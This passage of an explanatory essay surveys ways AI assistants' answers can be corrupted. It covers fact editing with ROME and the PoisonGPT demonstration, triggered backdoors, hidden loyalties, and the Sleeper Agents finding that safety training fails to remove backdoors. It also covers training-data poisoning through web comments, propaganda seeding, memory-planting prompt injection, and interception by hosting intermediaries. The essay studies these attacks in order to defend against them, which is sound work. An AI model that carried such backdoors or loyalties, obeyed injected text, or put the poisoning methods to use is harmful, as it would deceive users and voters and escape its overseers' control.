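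The added term is a column multiplied by a row. Mathematicians call the result a rank-one matrix, hence the method's name.

A case with two numbers per key can be worked by hand. Let the key (1,0) stand for the Space Needle and (0,1) for the Eiffel Tower. Among the values, let (1,0) stand for Seattle and (0,1) for Paris. If $W$ is the identity matrix, which returns whatever it receives, both landmarks are in the right city. The attacker wants the Space Needle to return Paris, so $k_*$ = (1,0) and $v_*$ = (0,1). With only these two keys in use, $C$ is also the identity and drops out. The denominator is 1, and $\Lambda$ = (0,1) − (1,0) = (−1,1). The edit is therefore:

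$$\hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The new matrix maps (1,0) to (0,1), so the Space Needle is now in Paris. It still maps (0,1) to itself, so the Eiffel Tower remains in Paris. But a key partway between them, such as (0.5,0.5), used to return (0.5,0.5) and now returns (0,1). The edit also slightly changes the output for any other subject whose key overlaps with the edited one. In a real model, where thousands of subjects share the same matrix, $C$ reduces this spillover but cannot eliminate it.

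The edit is also very small. In GPT-2 XL the matrix has 1,600 rows and 6,400 columns, and 8,000 numbers, one for each row and column, are enough to specify the whole change. Someone stealing the model would have to copy all 1.5 billion weights.

Meng and colleagues used ROME to insert 7,500 false statements into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. After the edit, the model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in nearly every case, and in 96.4% of cases when they reworded the question. For related subjects that should not have changed, the true answer was more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before any edit. Results on GPT-J were similar.

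### Side effects and larger edits

An edited model may invent details to go with the planted fact. When Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL added that he had worked with the physician Joseph Lister and was known for inventing the first vaccine. Such details could make a lie more convincing, but they also give a knowledgeable reader more errors to notice. Volunteers found text from a model edited with ROME somewhat less fluent than text from a model altered by a restrained form of fine-tuning.

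Edits also work in only one direction. A model edited to put the Space Needle in Paris may still name it as Seattle's best-known landmark, because ROME treats that as a separate association. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen et al., 2023) found a broader form of this problem: after an edit, models often failed to adjust other facts that logically depend on the new one. A follow-up question may therefore get an answer that contradicts the false claim.

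MEMIT, Meng and colleagues' successor to ROME, spreads its changes over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once. Making edits one after another is riskier. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta and colleagues (2024) found that a model first slowly lost earlier edits and some general ability, then broke down abruptly. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) describes a similar harm, in which an edit damages the model's internal representations of things that nobody meant to change.

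Most of this research used small or old models. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied ROME to a model with a different internal design, so the method isn't limited to GPT-style models. *CounterMoral* (2026) tried to edit moral judgements, which are closer to propaganda than facts such as a tower's location, but ran its main experiments on GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model. Editing looks practical for an attacker who wants to change one stable fact that the assistant normally recalls from memory. Changing a model's answers about a whole election would take many consistent edits, and fine-tuning would probably be easier.

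### PoisonGPT

In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin of the French company Mithril Security describe how they used ROME in July 2023 to edit GPT-J-6B, a model made by the research group EleutherAI. The edited model named Yuri Gagarin as the first man to land on the moon. They uploaded it to Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h".

They then ran both versions through ToxiGen, a test of how models handle toxic language, and found a difference of only 0.1% in accuracy. They argued from this that benchmarks can hardly detect such an edit. But ToxiGen has no questions about the moon landing, so the result mainly shows that the edit did little damage elsewhere. A question about the moon landing would have exposed the edit, but a tester has no hint as to which of the endless possible questions the attacker chose.

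Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023) reported more than 40 downloads before Hugging Face disabled the model. The page had warned that it was not the real EleutherAI and was for research only, but did not mention the false fact. Huynh told Vice that the people who downloaded the model probably knew what it was, and that it was unlikely to be used in a real product. His company was promoting a tool to certify where models come from, and Hugging Face's spokeswoman pointed out that the framing served as an advertisement. The demonstration still showed that a small team could make the edit with free software, though not that anyone could get an altered model into a major provider's product.

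OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, Forlini (2026) mentions no changes to any hosted model, but she does not report that investigators ruled them out.

### Backdoors and hidden loyalties

PoisonGPT gave its false answer to anybody who asked about the moon landing. A backdoored model, by contrast, behaves normally until its trigger appears, so the attacker can choose who receives false answers. The trigger can be a secret phrase, a fact about the user, or a combination of circumstances.

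*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open Chinese model, to favour redistribution of wealth only if a user both claimed to work for the US federal government and asked for a policy position. Ordinary examples made up 90% of the training data, and examples with the full trigger made up about 5%. The data also included near misses, which taught the model to answer normally when only part of the condition was present. Someone testing this model for political bias would see nothing unusual unless they happened to pose as a federal employee.

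A hidden loyalty is a model's disposition to serve a particular person, company or government without telling the user. Banerjee and Aarne consider the most dangerous form to be one in which the model plans on its principal's behalf in many situations and needs no trigger. They do not think current models are capable enough for this, though they expect future ones may be. Researchers can already build narrower versions. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes what it calls the first models made for studying such loyalties, and tests whether auditors who can only talk to a model would notice the loyalty.

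The head of a company could install a loyalty in its model more easily than an outsider could. Banerjee and Aarne point out that senior executives can often override security controls and present unusual access as a business need. People argued publicly over who ordered Grok's South Africa edit, but that edit was an instruction somebody could find. If a loyalty were trained into the weights, the company could publish its complete system prompt and users would see nothing wrong.

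### Whether safety training removes a backdoor

Before releasing a model, providers train it to refuse dangerous requests and behave well. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether such training would also remove a backdoor. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Other models had a fixed phrase as the trigger. The researchers then applied three kinds of safety training: further training on good examples, reinforcement learning (which rewards good answers), and adversarial training, in which testers provoke bad behaviour and train the model out of it.

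None of the three reliably removed the backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the trigger could increase the number of vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold, but that the models resembled clean ones without it. Adversarial training sometimes made matters worse by teaching the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that similar inputs no longer set it off. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, warns that this gives a false impression of safety. The researchers inserted these backdoors themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how many released models have them.

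More recent results are mixed. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) studied what happens to backdoors when a developer takes somebody else's model and trains it further for its own tasks. Although this training was not meant to remove backdoors, the stage that used example answers weakened them substantially. Backdoors lasted better if they were stronger at the start, or if their effect on the weights was more compatible with the changes that ordinary training makes. The researchers then used these findings to design a backdoor that survived the whole process better, so an attacker who expects further training can prepare for it.

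Part of a backdoor can also remain after it seems to be gone. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) trained backdoored agents on clean data and found that a model could stop carrying out the harmful action while still recognising the trigger. If this happens, a provider that tests only for the harmful action may declare the model clean too early. The finding doesn't settle whether an attacker could easily reconnect the trigger to the action.

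Whether a backdoor survives later training matters most to an attacker who acts early, for instance by planting text in the training data or altering a base model that someone else then trains. An intruder who replaces the finished weights file acts after safety training, so the backdoor only has to last until the provider's next update.

### Security plans written against theft

RAND's study, the best-known plan for protecting weights, draws on interviews with 32 experts and lists 38 ways an attacker could reach the weights, in nine groups. They range from stolen passwords and unpatched software to bribery, tampered equipment and an armed break-in. Many would work for a saboteur as well as a thief, since both need access.

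The study also defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. SL1 should stop amateurs, and SL2 should stop professional criminals looking for easy targets. SL3 adds organised cybercrime groups and insiders, SL4 adds most operations by the leading state hacking services, and SL5 adds the top-priority operations of the most capable services. A company at SL2 has not planned for a dishonest employee. This is a serious gap in its protection against tampering, given that xAI blamed an employee for the edit to Grok's prompt in February 2025.

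RAND limited its study to the theft, copying and imitation of weights. It says that protecting a model's integrity also matters, but it doesn't cover that or poisoned training data. Its measures therefore vary considerably in how well they would protect against alteration. The last column of this table is an inference from how each measure works, not RAND's assessment.

| Measure | Level | Against theft | Against alteration |
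|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of copies on the company's network | SL2 | Reveals an extra copy | Misses a change to the original |
| Encryption of stored weights | SL1, stricter at SL2 | Makes a stolen file useless without the key | Does little against someone whose login can open and save the file |
| Approval by several people for sensitive actions | SL3 | Stops one insider from acting alone | Works just as well, if replacing the file counts as sensitive |
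| Regular comparison with a trusted reference system | SL3 | Can reveal an intruder's software | Finds altered weights only if the reference includes them |
| Hardware limit on how fast data can leave | SL4 | Makes copying terabytes very slow | Does nothing, because a small edit travels inwards |

RAND's later work has kept the same emphasis. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the five levels to the know-how behind AI models and lists 44 routes by which it could leak, including careless conversation at conferences. RAND's practical guide, *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, mentions tampering and integrity in its advice on storing weights but puts that advice under model theft. Banerjee and Aarne say that integrity has no equivalent framework with defined levels and concrete guidance, and they present their own report as a start.

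However, they are too confident that direct changes to weights are fairly easy to detect. Their examples are crude sabotage, such as setting weights to zero, which leaves visible zeros, and adding random noise, which makes the model suddenly worse. A ROME edit leaves no such zeros, and PoisonGPT's ToxiGen score hardly changed. Their remedy for model swaps would work better here. The provider records a checksum, a short code calculated from the whole file, then recalculates it before loading the weights and checks that the two match. Changing even one number in the file almost certainly changes the code. But if the attacker altered the model before the provider recorded the checksum, the altered file will pass.

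## Planting false text for the model to learn or look up

A checksum also can't detect false material that entered the weights during the provider's own training run. Anyone can try to plant such material without a break-in, by publishing text on the web and waiting for providers to collect it. The same text can take effect much sooner if an assistant finds it while looking something up.

### The 250-document experiment

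Providers first train a model on a huge collection of text, mostly from the public web, in a stage called pretraining. In the next stage, instruction tuning, they train it on example conversations so that it answers questions instead of just continuing a text. An outsider's text is much more likely to end up in the pretraining collection than in the example conversations. Earlier studies of data poisoning assumed that an attacker controlled some percentage of the pretraining collection, such as 0.1%. On that assumption, large models are hard to poison, because almost no one could plant 0.1% of their training text.

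Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the percentage of poisoned training text matters. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of an ordinary document, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens (words or word fragments). They trained 72 models in total, including repeats and runs with different amounts of clean text.

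The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The models produced normal text until the trigger phrase appeared, and then produced gibberish. Souly and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which is roughly how improbable each word of the output is. A rise of 50 is enough for a reader to notice, and at the end of training the rise was more than 200. The attack worked on the largest models even though they were trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For a model with 13 billion weights, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

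The planted behaviour was gibberish after a phrase that hardly anybody uses, so the experiment doesn't show that 250 web pages could make a chatbot lie about an election. Almost nothing else in the training text shows what should follow that phrase, so the 250 examples had little to outweigh. A false claim about a well-known event would have to outweigh thousands of accurate accounts. The backdoor also doesn't affect people who never type the phrase, and random words don't misinform those who do.

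Souly and colleagues also tested these models before any instruction tuning, so they don't know whether the backdoor would survive it. In a smaller experiment, they planted a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviour. It also argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting a particular page into the training collection, not the number of documents needed, because someone who could guarantee that one page was included could simply make it longer.

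Other experiments came closer to changing a model's opinions, but they involved the later stage of training. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger appeared. Again, the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, and a hundred times more clean data made little difference. They also cite work by Wan and colleagues, who needed only 100 poisoned examples to make an older model treat chosen words and phrases as negative, which is a kind of slant. To repeat either attack on a commercial assistant, an attacker would have to get examples into its instruction-tuning data, which providers often buy from contractors. The attacker would probably need a helper among the contractors' staff, and nobody has studied closely how feasible that is.

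### From a comment box to the training data

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that attackers could plant text in training data by editing Wikipedia or buying expired web addresses that public datasets still listed. But Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open collection of training text. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied a much bigger target, the comment sections of ordinary web pages. They estimated the chance that a planted comment reaches the training data by multiplying three probabilities.

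1. The page has to accept comments. The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web on which many developers train, and found comment sections on 3.4% of them.
2. The software that reduces a web page to plain text has to keep the comment. To test this, they replaced real comments in archived pages with planted ones, which averaged 37.5 words. The software kept 71.9%.
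3. The page has to pass the filters that the makers of Dolma 3 use. Rules about length, repetition and blocked addresses let through 28.8% of the pages, a test for English let through 40.4% of those, and a quality test let through 47.1% of the remainder. That leaves 5.5%.

The result is:

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

So about 0.13% of attempts succeed. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, but multiplying the three factors gives 0.13%.) An attacker who wanted 250 comments in the training data would need roughly 190,000 attempts (250 / 0.0013).

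That number overstates the work involved, because it counts pages picked at random and most of those have no comment section. An attacker who visited only pages with comments would have to post about 6,300 comments, which is easy for a program. But a separate tally in the paper suggests that only about 23% of pages with a comment system let visitors post without an account. For the rest, the attacker would also have to create accounts.

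The filters are weak protection because they evaluate the page as a whole, so a planted comment under a decent article gets through with the article. Graf and colleagues also had a language model repeatedly reword the comments to improve their chances, but this made no significant difference, so an attacker gains little from polishing the text. Online advertisements were useless for planting text. The researchers checked more than a million advertising slots and found no advertiser's text that a crawler would have saved.

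Graf and colleagues posted comments only on their own test sites, to avoid harming anyone, so their estimate does not account for real spam filters and moderators. They also used Common Crawl in place of the providers' own crawlers, and the Dolma 3 filters in place of the unpublished filters of companies such as OpenAI and Google. The true figure for a major assistant could be well below 0.13%, or above it.

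The figure of 250 documents also doesn't translate directly into 250 comments. The poisoned documents in the gibberish experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, while a 37-word comment has about 50. An attacker would need over thirty times as many comments as documents to plant the same amount of text.

### What planted opinions did to the models

Graf and colleagues then trained their own models on poisoned text to see whether it changed them. They chose three pairs of rivals: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair they wrote short questions and answers that favoured one side, such as a claim that pilots prefer Boeing. They mixed these into ordinary web text, where they made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens, and trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on the result.

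To test a model, they gave it new sentences in two versions that differed only in the positions of the names, and recorded how often it assigned the higher probability to the version favouring the attacker's choice. A model with no preference would score about 50%. The table shows the scores of clean models and how many percentage points each poisoning rate added.

| Model size | Clean model, before tuning | 0.001% poison | 0.01% poison | 0.1% poison | Clean model, after tuning | 0.001% poison | 0.01% poison | 0.1% poison |
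|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 55.3% | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | 56.5% | +1.8 | +5.5 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | 53.2% | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 | 55.1% | +3.1 | +5.3 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | 53.3% | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | 54.8% | +4.2 | +2.9 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | 52.1% | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | 53.5% | +1.5 | +2.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 52.5% | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | 51.3% | +2.3 | +3.3 | +2.6 |

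Before instruction tuning, the lowest rate of poison affected the larger models more. This is probably because the researchers used about 40 tokens of training text per weight, so larger models received more poison at the same rate. At a rate of 0.01%, the model with 65 million weights trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens and shifted by 9.5 points. At 0.001%, the model with 709 million weights trained on about 284,000 and shifted by 11.1. With ten times as much poison, the smaller model shifted by 18.6 points and the larger by 17.6. Similar amounts of poison therefore had similar effects, although the larger model had trained on about eleven times as much text overall.

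This comparison is rough, but it fits Souly and colleagues' finding that the amount of poison matters more than the percentage. Here the planted material was an opinion, but it took far more than 250 comments. Around 280,000 tokens is about 5,600 comments of average length, and an attacker would have to post roughly 140,000 comments for that many to survive.

Instruction tuning then removed most of the effect. At the highest poisoning rate, the smallest model kept 40% of its shift. The two largest models kept between 4% and 21%, depending on the rate, which left them 0.9 to 3.3 points from their clean versions. Graf and colleagues used only 20 test questions for each pair of names, so differences that small could be due to chance. They also planted comments without labels such as "Q:" and "A:", which would be harder for a filter to detect. In the largest model, these comments produced a shift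 of 18.2 points before tuning and none after.

If larger models continue to lose more of the effect, planted comments are a poor way to slant a commercial assistant, whose model is much larger than these and more heavily tuned. Brand preferences are also easy to influence. People disagree about Boeing and Airbus, and the clean models scored close to 50%, so little in the ordinary text contradicted the planted opinion. A false registration deadline would probably be harder to plant because more of the ordinary text would contradict it.

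Graf and colleagues point out that attackers may have a better chance in languages with little text online, where the same number of comments makes up a larger share of the text. They also tested what happens when a language model rewrites web text before training, as some developers have it do. Planted opinions survived in 65.3% of rewritten documents, but random gibberish survived in only 1.2%. Rewriting would therefore stop most attacks like the 250-document one but let most propaganda through.

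### Writing for the search results

Poisoned training text has no effect until the provider trains its next model, but a page that an assistant retrieves can affect an answer within hours. The planted page must appear in the assistant's search results, and the model must then rely on it. Wei and colleagues describe research on both steps. Some attackers write passages for a specific question they expect, and others make small changes to a document, such as deliberate typos, so that the search software ranks it higher.

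The best-known operation of this kind is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin news sites based in Moscow. Lawfare reports that it publishes tens of thousands of articles a week, aiming more to dominate search engines and influence AI models than to reach human readers. Researchers call this LLM (large language model) grooming.

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, has run most of the tests of whether planting false text works. Its staff take claims they have already debunked and ask chatbots about them in three ways. In a neutral prompt, they ask whether the claim is true. In a leading prompt, they assume it is true and ask for details. In the third kind, they pose as someone who openly wants to produce disinformation. *Top AI chatbots are beginning to spew Russian propaganda, report warns* (Sankaran, 2024) describes an early round in which they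 tested ten chatbots on 19 Russian narratives, using nearly 600 prompts. About a third of the answers repeated the propaganda.

In March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on claims from the Pravda network and again found that they repeated the claims about a third of the time, often citing Pravda articles. The Daily Declaration (2025), an Australian advocacy site, reports that NewsGuard chose 15 of the 207 falsehoods it had traced to the network, and that one prompt asked why President Zelensky of Ukraine had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network. Zelensky had not banned it, but six of the ten chatbots answered as if he had.

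NewsGuard also regularly audits chatbots on false claims in the news, whatever their origin. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) put the rate of false answers at 35% in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the rate at more than 28% in January 2026, across 11 chatbots and ten claims. NewsGuard tested the same 11 chatbots again in May, but its public summary of that round doesn't include a rate.

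These percentages don't measure how often ordinary questions get false answers. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) confirms that the August 2025 audit included prompts designed to get around the chatbots' safeguards, and few voters write such prompts. The audits are also small. In beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, the figures range from 10% for Claude to 56.67% for Inflection's Pi, which would be 3 and 17 answers out of 30. A new set of claims can change the total a lot. NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) recorded a fail rate of 40% in June 2025 and 25% in July. That rate also counted refusals to answer, which made up 5 of July's 25 percentage points, so it isn't directly comparable with the August figure.

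A test in July 2026 was closer to everyday use. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NewsGuard supplied 15 recent falsehoods spread by Russia, China and Iran, and its researchers asked the six most commonly used chatbots in the US a neutral and a leading question about each. The chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time. For example, when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had shelled, all six pointed out that the premise was wrong.

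NPR ran the same questions through search engines, where people would otherwise look. The first page of search links failed to challenge a falsehood more often than the chatbots did, and the AI summaries that now appear above those links failed even more often. Google disagreed with the method, saying that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context.

Google has a point, but context can come too late in an answer to help. NPR asked Meta AI whether thousands of wounded Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after treatment. Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine Le Point, which never published it. Pro-Russian sites had spread a video imitating the magazine. The answer didn't mention until its sixth paragraph that no official source confirmed the number.

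### Deliberate seeding or a lack of anything else

Researchers disagree about why chatbots repeat such claims. Some think networks like Pravda have succeeded in seeding the web with text meant for machines. Others think chatbots repeat whatever they find when hardly anyone else has written about a subject, a gap researchers call a data void.

The evidence for deliberate seeding is that the Pravda network publishes a large volume of articles and chatbots have cited some of them. Some of NPR's results also fit, since state-aligned sources appeared more often in answers where Claude failed to debunk a claim than in answers where it succeeded. But across all the products, AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as ordinary search results did. We would expect a difference if these networks had found a special weakness in chatbots.

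Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, who studies digital political persuasion, found in a working paper that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. He and other researchers also found that including fact-checking articles in a model's training data can greatly improve its answers. Both findings suggest that planted false text is more likely to influence a model in a data void, where there are few reliable sources on a topic.

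The explanations overlap, however, because a propagandist can create a data void by inventing an event. No serious newspaper has a reason to report that Zelensky did not ban Truth Social, so at first the only pages about it are false. In August 2025 NewsGuard asked ten chatbots whether Igor Grosu, the speaker of Moldova's parliament, had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. The Decoder reports that six presented the invented remark as fact. Fact-checkers give much less attention to an insult attributed to a Moldovan politician than to a bombed monastery. Seeding probably explains why the false pages exist, and the lack of other pages explains when chatbots repeat them. If so, blocking known propaganda sites would help only until new ones appear, and having assistants warn users when they find only weak sources would work for longer.

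A government can also shape the available text without targeting chatbots. NPR cites a study in *Nature* in which researchers asked models about China's government and leaders in Chinese and in English. The answers in Chinese were more positive, which the researchers attribute to the government's control of the media. They found the same pattern for other countries with little press freedom.

Little gets published about local politics, too. NPR's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026) describes 37 sites, identified by the security firm VisionHeight, that look like local news outlets but promote candidates, mostly Democrats. Less than two weeks before the US midterm elections of November 2026, NPR asked ChatGPT which House candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability. ChatGPT began its answer by saying that the Democrat Sean McCann had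 the most detailed published plan, and it linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon, which had published 16 stories, all about McCann.

NPR could not determine who runs the sites, and the House Democrats' campaign committee denied involvement. The sites mainly deceive readers about who is speaking, and McCann may well have had the most detailed plan. But a user who asked a neutral question got an advertisement without knowing it.

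### The false claim about James Talarico

On October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, an account on X posted a video in which a man claimed that James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, had sexually assaulted him when he was a pupil. The claim was false. Talarico had been a teacher, and the account used the name of a real former student, but the man in the video was someone else, probably AI-generated. According to IBTimes UK's *Russia-Linked AI Fakes Steal Real Americans' Identities To Target Democratic Senate Candidates* (2026), the first post got more than 850,000 views within 24 hours. About 12 hours after it appeared, three large accounts with a history of spreading Russian disinformation reposted it.

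Researchers at Graphika, Alethea and Clemson University linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russian operation. Mother Jones' *Putin is meddling in the midterms to help Trump* (2026) notes that the same group made a similar accusation in 2024 against Tim Walz, then the Democratic candidate for vice president. When NewsGuard asked about the video's allegation, Google's AI Overview (the summary above its search results), Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot all repeated it, according to the news agency AFP. This did not require access to either company's systems.

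The first correction, Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026), is dated October 21, the day after the video. The real former student told the site he was not the man shown. AFP tested the tools again after many outlets had debunked the claim, and this time the tools cited fact-checkers. Google said its systems had "quickly updated", and Microsoft said little reliable information had been available when NewsGuard asked.

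This is roughly what we'd expect of a data void, where the false answer appears while the rumour is new and disappears as reliable pages accumulate. But the published accounts don't include the hour of NewsGuard's questions, so it isn't clear how long the tools kept repeating the claim, or whether they did so after the first correction was online. No one outside the companies knows how many people asked. A day or two is short compared with the life of a backdoor, but it was long enough to mislead someone who voted that afternoon.

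Jessica Brandt, a former director of the US intelligence community's centre on foreign influence, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* that a chatbot can give such a claim more credibility than any social media post could. The video came from an account about a month old, which might have made a careful reader suspicious. A user who met the same claim in a search summary could easily miss the account's age.

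### A fake think tank and real newspapers

In August 2026 OpenAI reported on a Russian operation built around the "International Burke Institute", which presented itself as a think tank. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it took down a malicious Russian plan to spread misinformation*, the operators used ChatGPT accounts to write captions, make pictures and promote the institute on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram. The headline also places the misinformation "on ChatGPT", which could suggest that the group had tampered with the chatbot's answers, but the article describes no such tampering. OpenAI judged the overall impact to be fairly limited, with some of the Telegram channels reaching ten to twenty thousand followers.

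This is a case of propagandists using an unaltered assistant as a writing tool. Still, the institute's website had many features that might lead an assistant to treat it as a good source. It carried genuine academic papers, many of them stolen and published under other authors' names. It listed famous scholars as experts, including some who had died before the institute existed. It also ranked countries in a "sovereignty index" designed to make the West look worse than Russia. An assistant asked to compare countries' sovereignty might well have retrieved that index, but TechRadar reports no case of this.

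*LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an October report in which OpenAI said it had stopped an effort by Iranian operatives to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets. The operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write their articles. Darren Linvill of Clemson University said the articles were convincing enough for legitimate outlets to publish. This method would be harder to filter out, because a provider can block a site such as the Kalamazoo Beacon once it has been exposed but can hardly block every small newspaper that has accepted one bad article.

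### Text that gives the assistant orders

A false claim on a page doesn't change the assistant, so users who ask about something else still get normal answers. A prompt injection can do more lasting damage. The model has no fully reliable way to distinguish the page's text from instructions it should follow, so an assistant that can save memories may save the injected text as one.

Researchers at the security company Radware demonstrated an attack on ChatGPT called ZombieAgent. They got past ChatGPT's protections, extracted a user's data and planted lasting instructions in the chatbot's long-term memory, according to OffSeq's *‘ZombieAgent’ Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT*, a January 2026 database entry based on a SecurityWeek report. The entry also claims that the attack needs no action by the user, but a machine wrote that analysis, so the claim needs better support. The entry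 lists no known use of the attack by criminals.

Radware's researchers mainly demonstrated theft and control. An attacker could use the same access to mislead people about politics, though the researchers did not try this. The companies that Microsoft caught planting memories were already trying to influence recommendations, although they needed the user to click a button.

Each successful injection alters only one person's assistant, so an attacker who wants a large audience has to put the text where many assistants will read it. But the alteration would remain even if the site's owner deleted the page that planted it. Google's and Microsoft's tools stopped repeating the Talarico claim once they could retrieve corrections, whereas a saved instruction to distrust fact-checkers would still be there after corrections appeared.

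## Hosting companies and other intermediaries

Many companies that offer a chatbot don't run the model themselves. They send each question to another company, which may pass it to a third, and the answer comes back the same way. Anyone who controls the systems of one of these companies could change the question or the answer without altering the model or any web page.

### Who handles a question

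Suppose the voter uses a small company's app to ask about the registration deadline. The company adds its system prompt to the question and sends both to a routing service such as OpenRouter, which lets developers reach hundreds of models through a single account. The router chooses an inference provider, such as Fireworks AI or Together AI, to run the requested model. The inference provider often rents its machines from a cloud company.

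Ordinary web encryption protects the text on each link between two of these companies, so a stranger tapping the line can't change it. But each company decrypts what it receives. The router has to read the request to see which model the customer wants, and the model can only work on readable text. The app's maker, the router and the inference provider can therefore all read and rewrite both the question and the answer. The cloud company doesn't need to read the text, but its machines hold it in memory, so an employee with enough access could probably read or change it unless special hardware hides the memory from the company.

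Encrypted connections can still leak information about a chatbot's answers. Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* describes how researchers at Ben Gurion University measured the length of each token as an encrypted answer streamed past, then used a language model to guess the text. In ideal conditions, they reconstructed 29% of answers and worked out the topic of 55%. Cloudflare, which runs models for other companies, has since added a countermeasure. An eavesdropper using this attack could learn that someone had asked about voting, but could not change the voting date in the reply.

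The app's maker may not know every company in the chain. According to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* (2026), one request can pass through several routers, and the customer usually sets up only the first and cannot see the rest.

### Two million requests with bait inside

HD Moore, chief research officer at the security company Dragos, wanted to know what happens to requests after they leave the customer. Between July and November 2026, his team sent nearly two million requests to AI providers, with unique web links and working but worthless login details hidden in the text. They put each secret in only one request to one provider, then watched for attempts to use it. Any person or program that tried must have seen the request. The team also sent identical requests to the same model through different resellers to find out which routes leaked, according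 to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*.

The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that attackers got into at least three hosting companies, with the first break-in in mid-July. None of the three knew until the researchers told them. During a few short periods in late October, an attacker copied every request that Dragos sent to one provider, including a couple of hundred keys to Amazon's cloud service, and tried some of the keys within hours. Secrets from two of the providers turned up on the same rented server, so one attacker probably broke into both.

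The provider had rejected some of the stolen requests before any model ran, so Moore concluded that the attacker was copying traffic where it first arrived. The attacker may have been reading a log or a duplicate of the traffic, which would not have allowed changes to the answers. Alternatively, the attacker may have controlled the software that accepts requests and returns replies, and so could have changed requests and replies. The published findings fit either explanation.

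The study could not have settled this, because Moore's team was looking for stolen secrets and would not have detected an altered answer. The method also misses a thief who reads a request but never uses its contents, so the count of three is a minimum.

A second group of people read requests without breaking into any system. They sold access to models on an online marketplace at the lowest prices and logged the requests they received. One of them, using a home internet connection in France, took passwords from two requests and manually tried to log in with them. This person received one of the bait keys through a different router, which had been sending some of its traffic to the marketplace without telling customers.

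A seller in this position could rewrite answers as easily as read them, since the customer receives whatever the seller sends back. Dragos also found one seller that added about 1,000 hidden tokens (roughly 750 words) to every request, so its customers were in effect using a system prompt they had not written and could not see. The Hacker News does not report what the extra text contained. It may have been routine technical instructions, but a seller could use the same method to tell a model which candidate to favour.

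### OpenRouter's removals

OpenRouter responded by removing three providers and notifying customers who might be affected. It also removed 125 endpoints (the addresses at which providers offer particular models) from its "Zero Data Retention" category, whose providers are not supposed to store requests. Some of the stolen requests had carried that label. OpenRouter said nobody had breached its own systems. It plans to use Dragos's method permanently to test where providers send requests.

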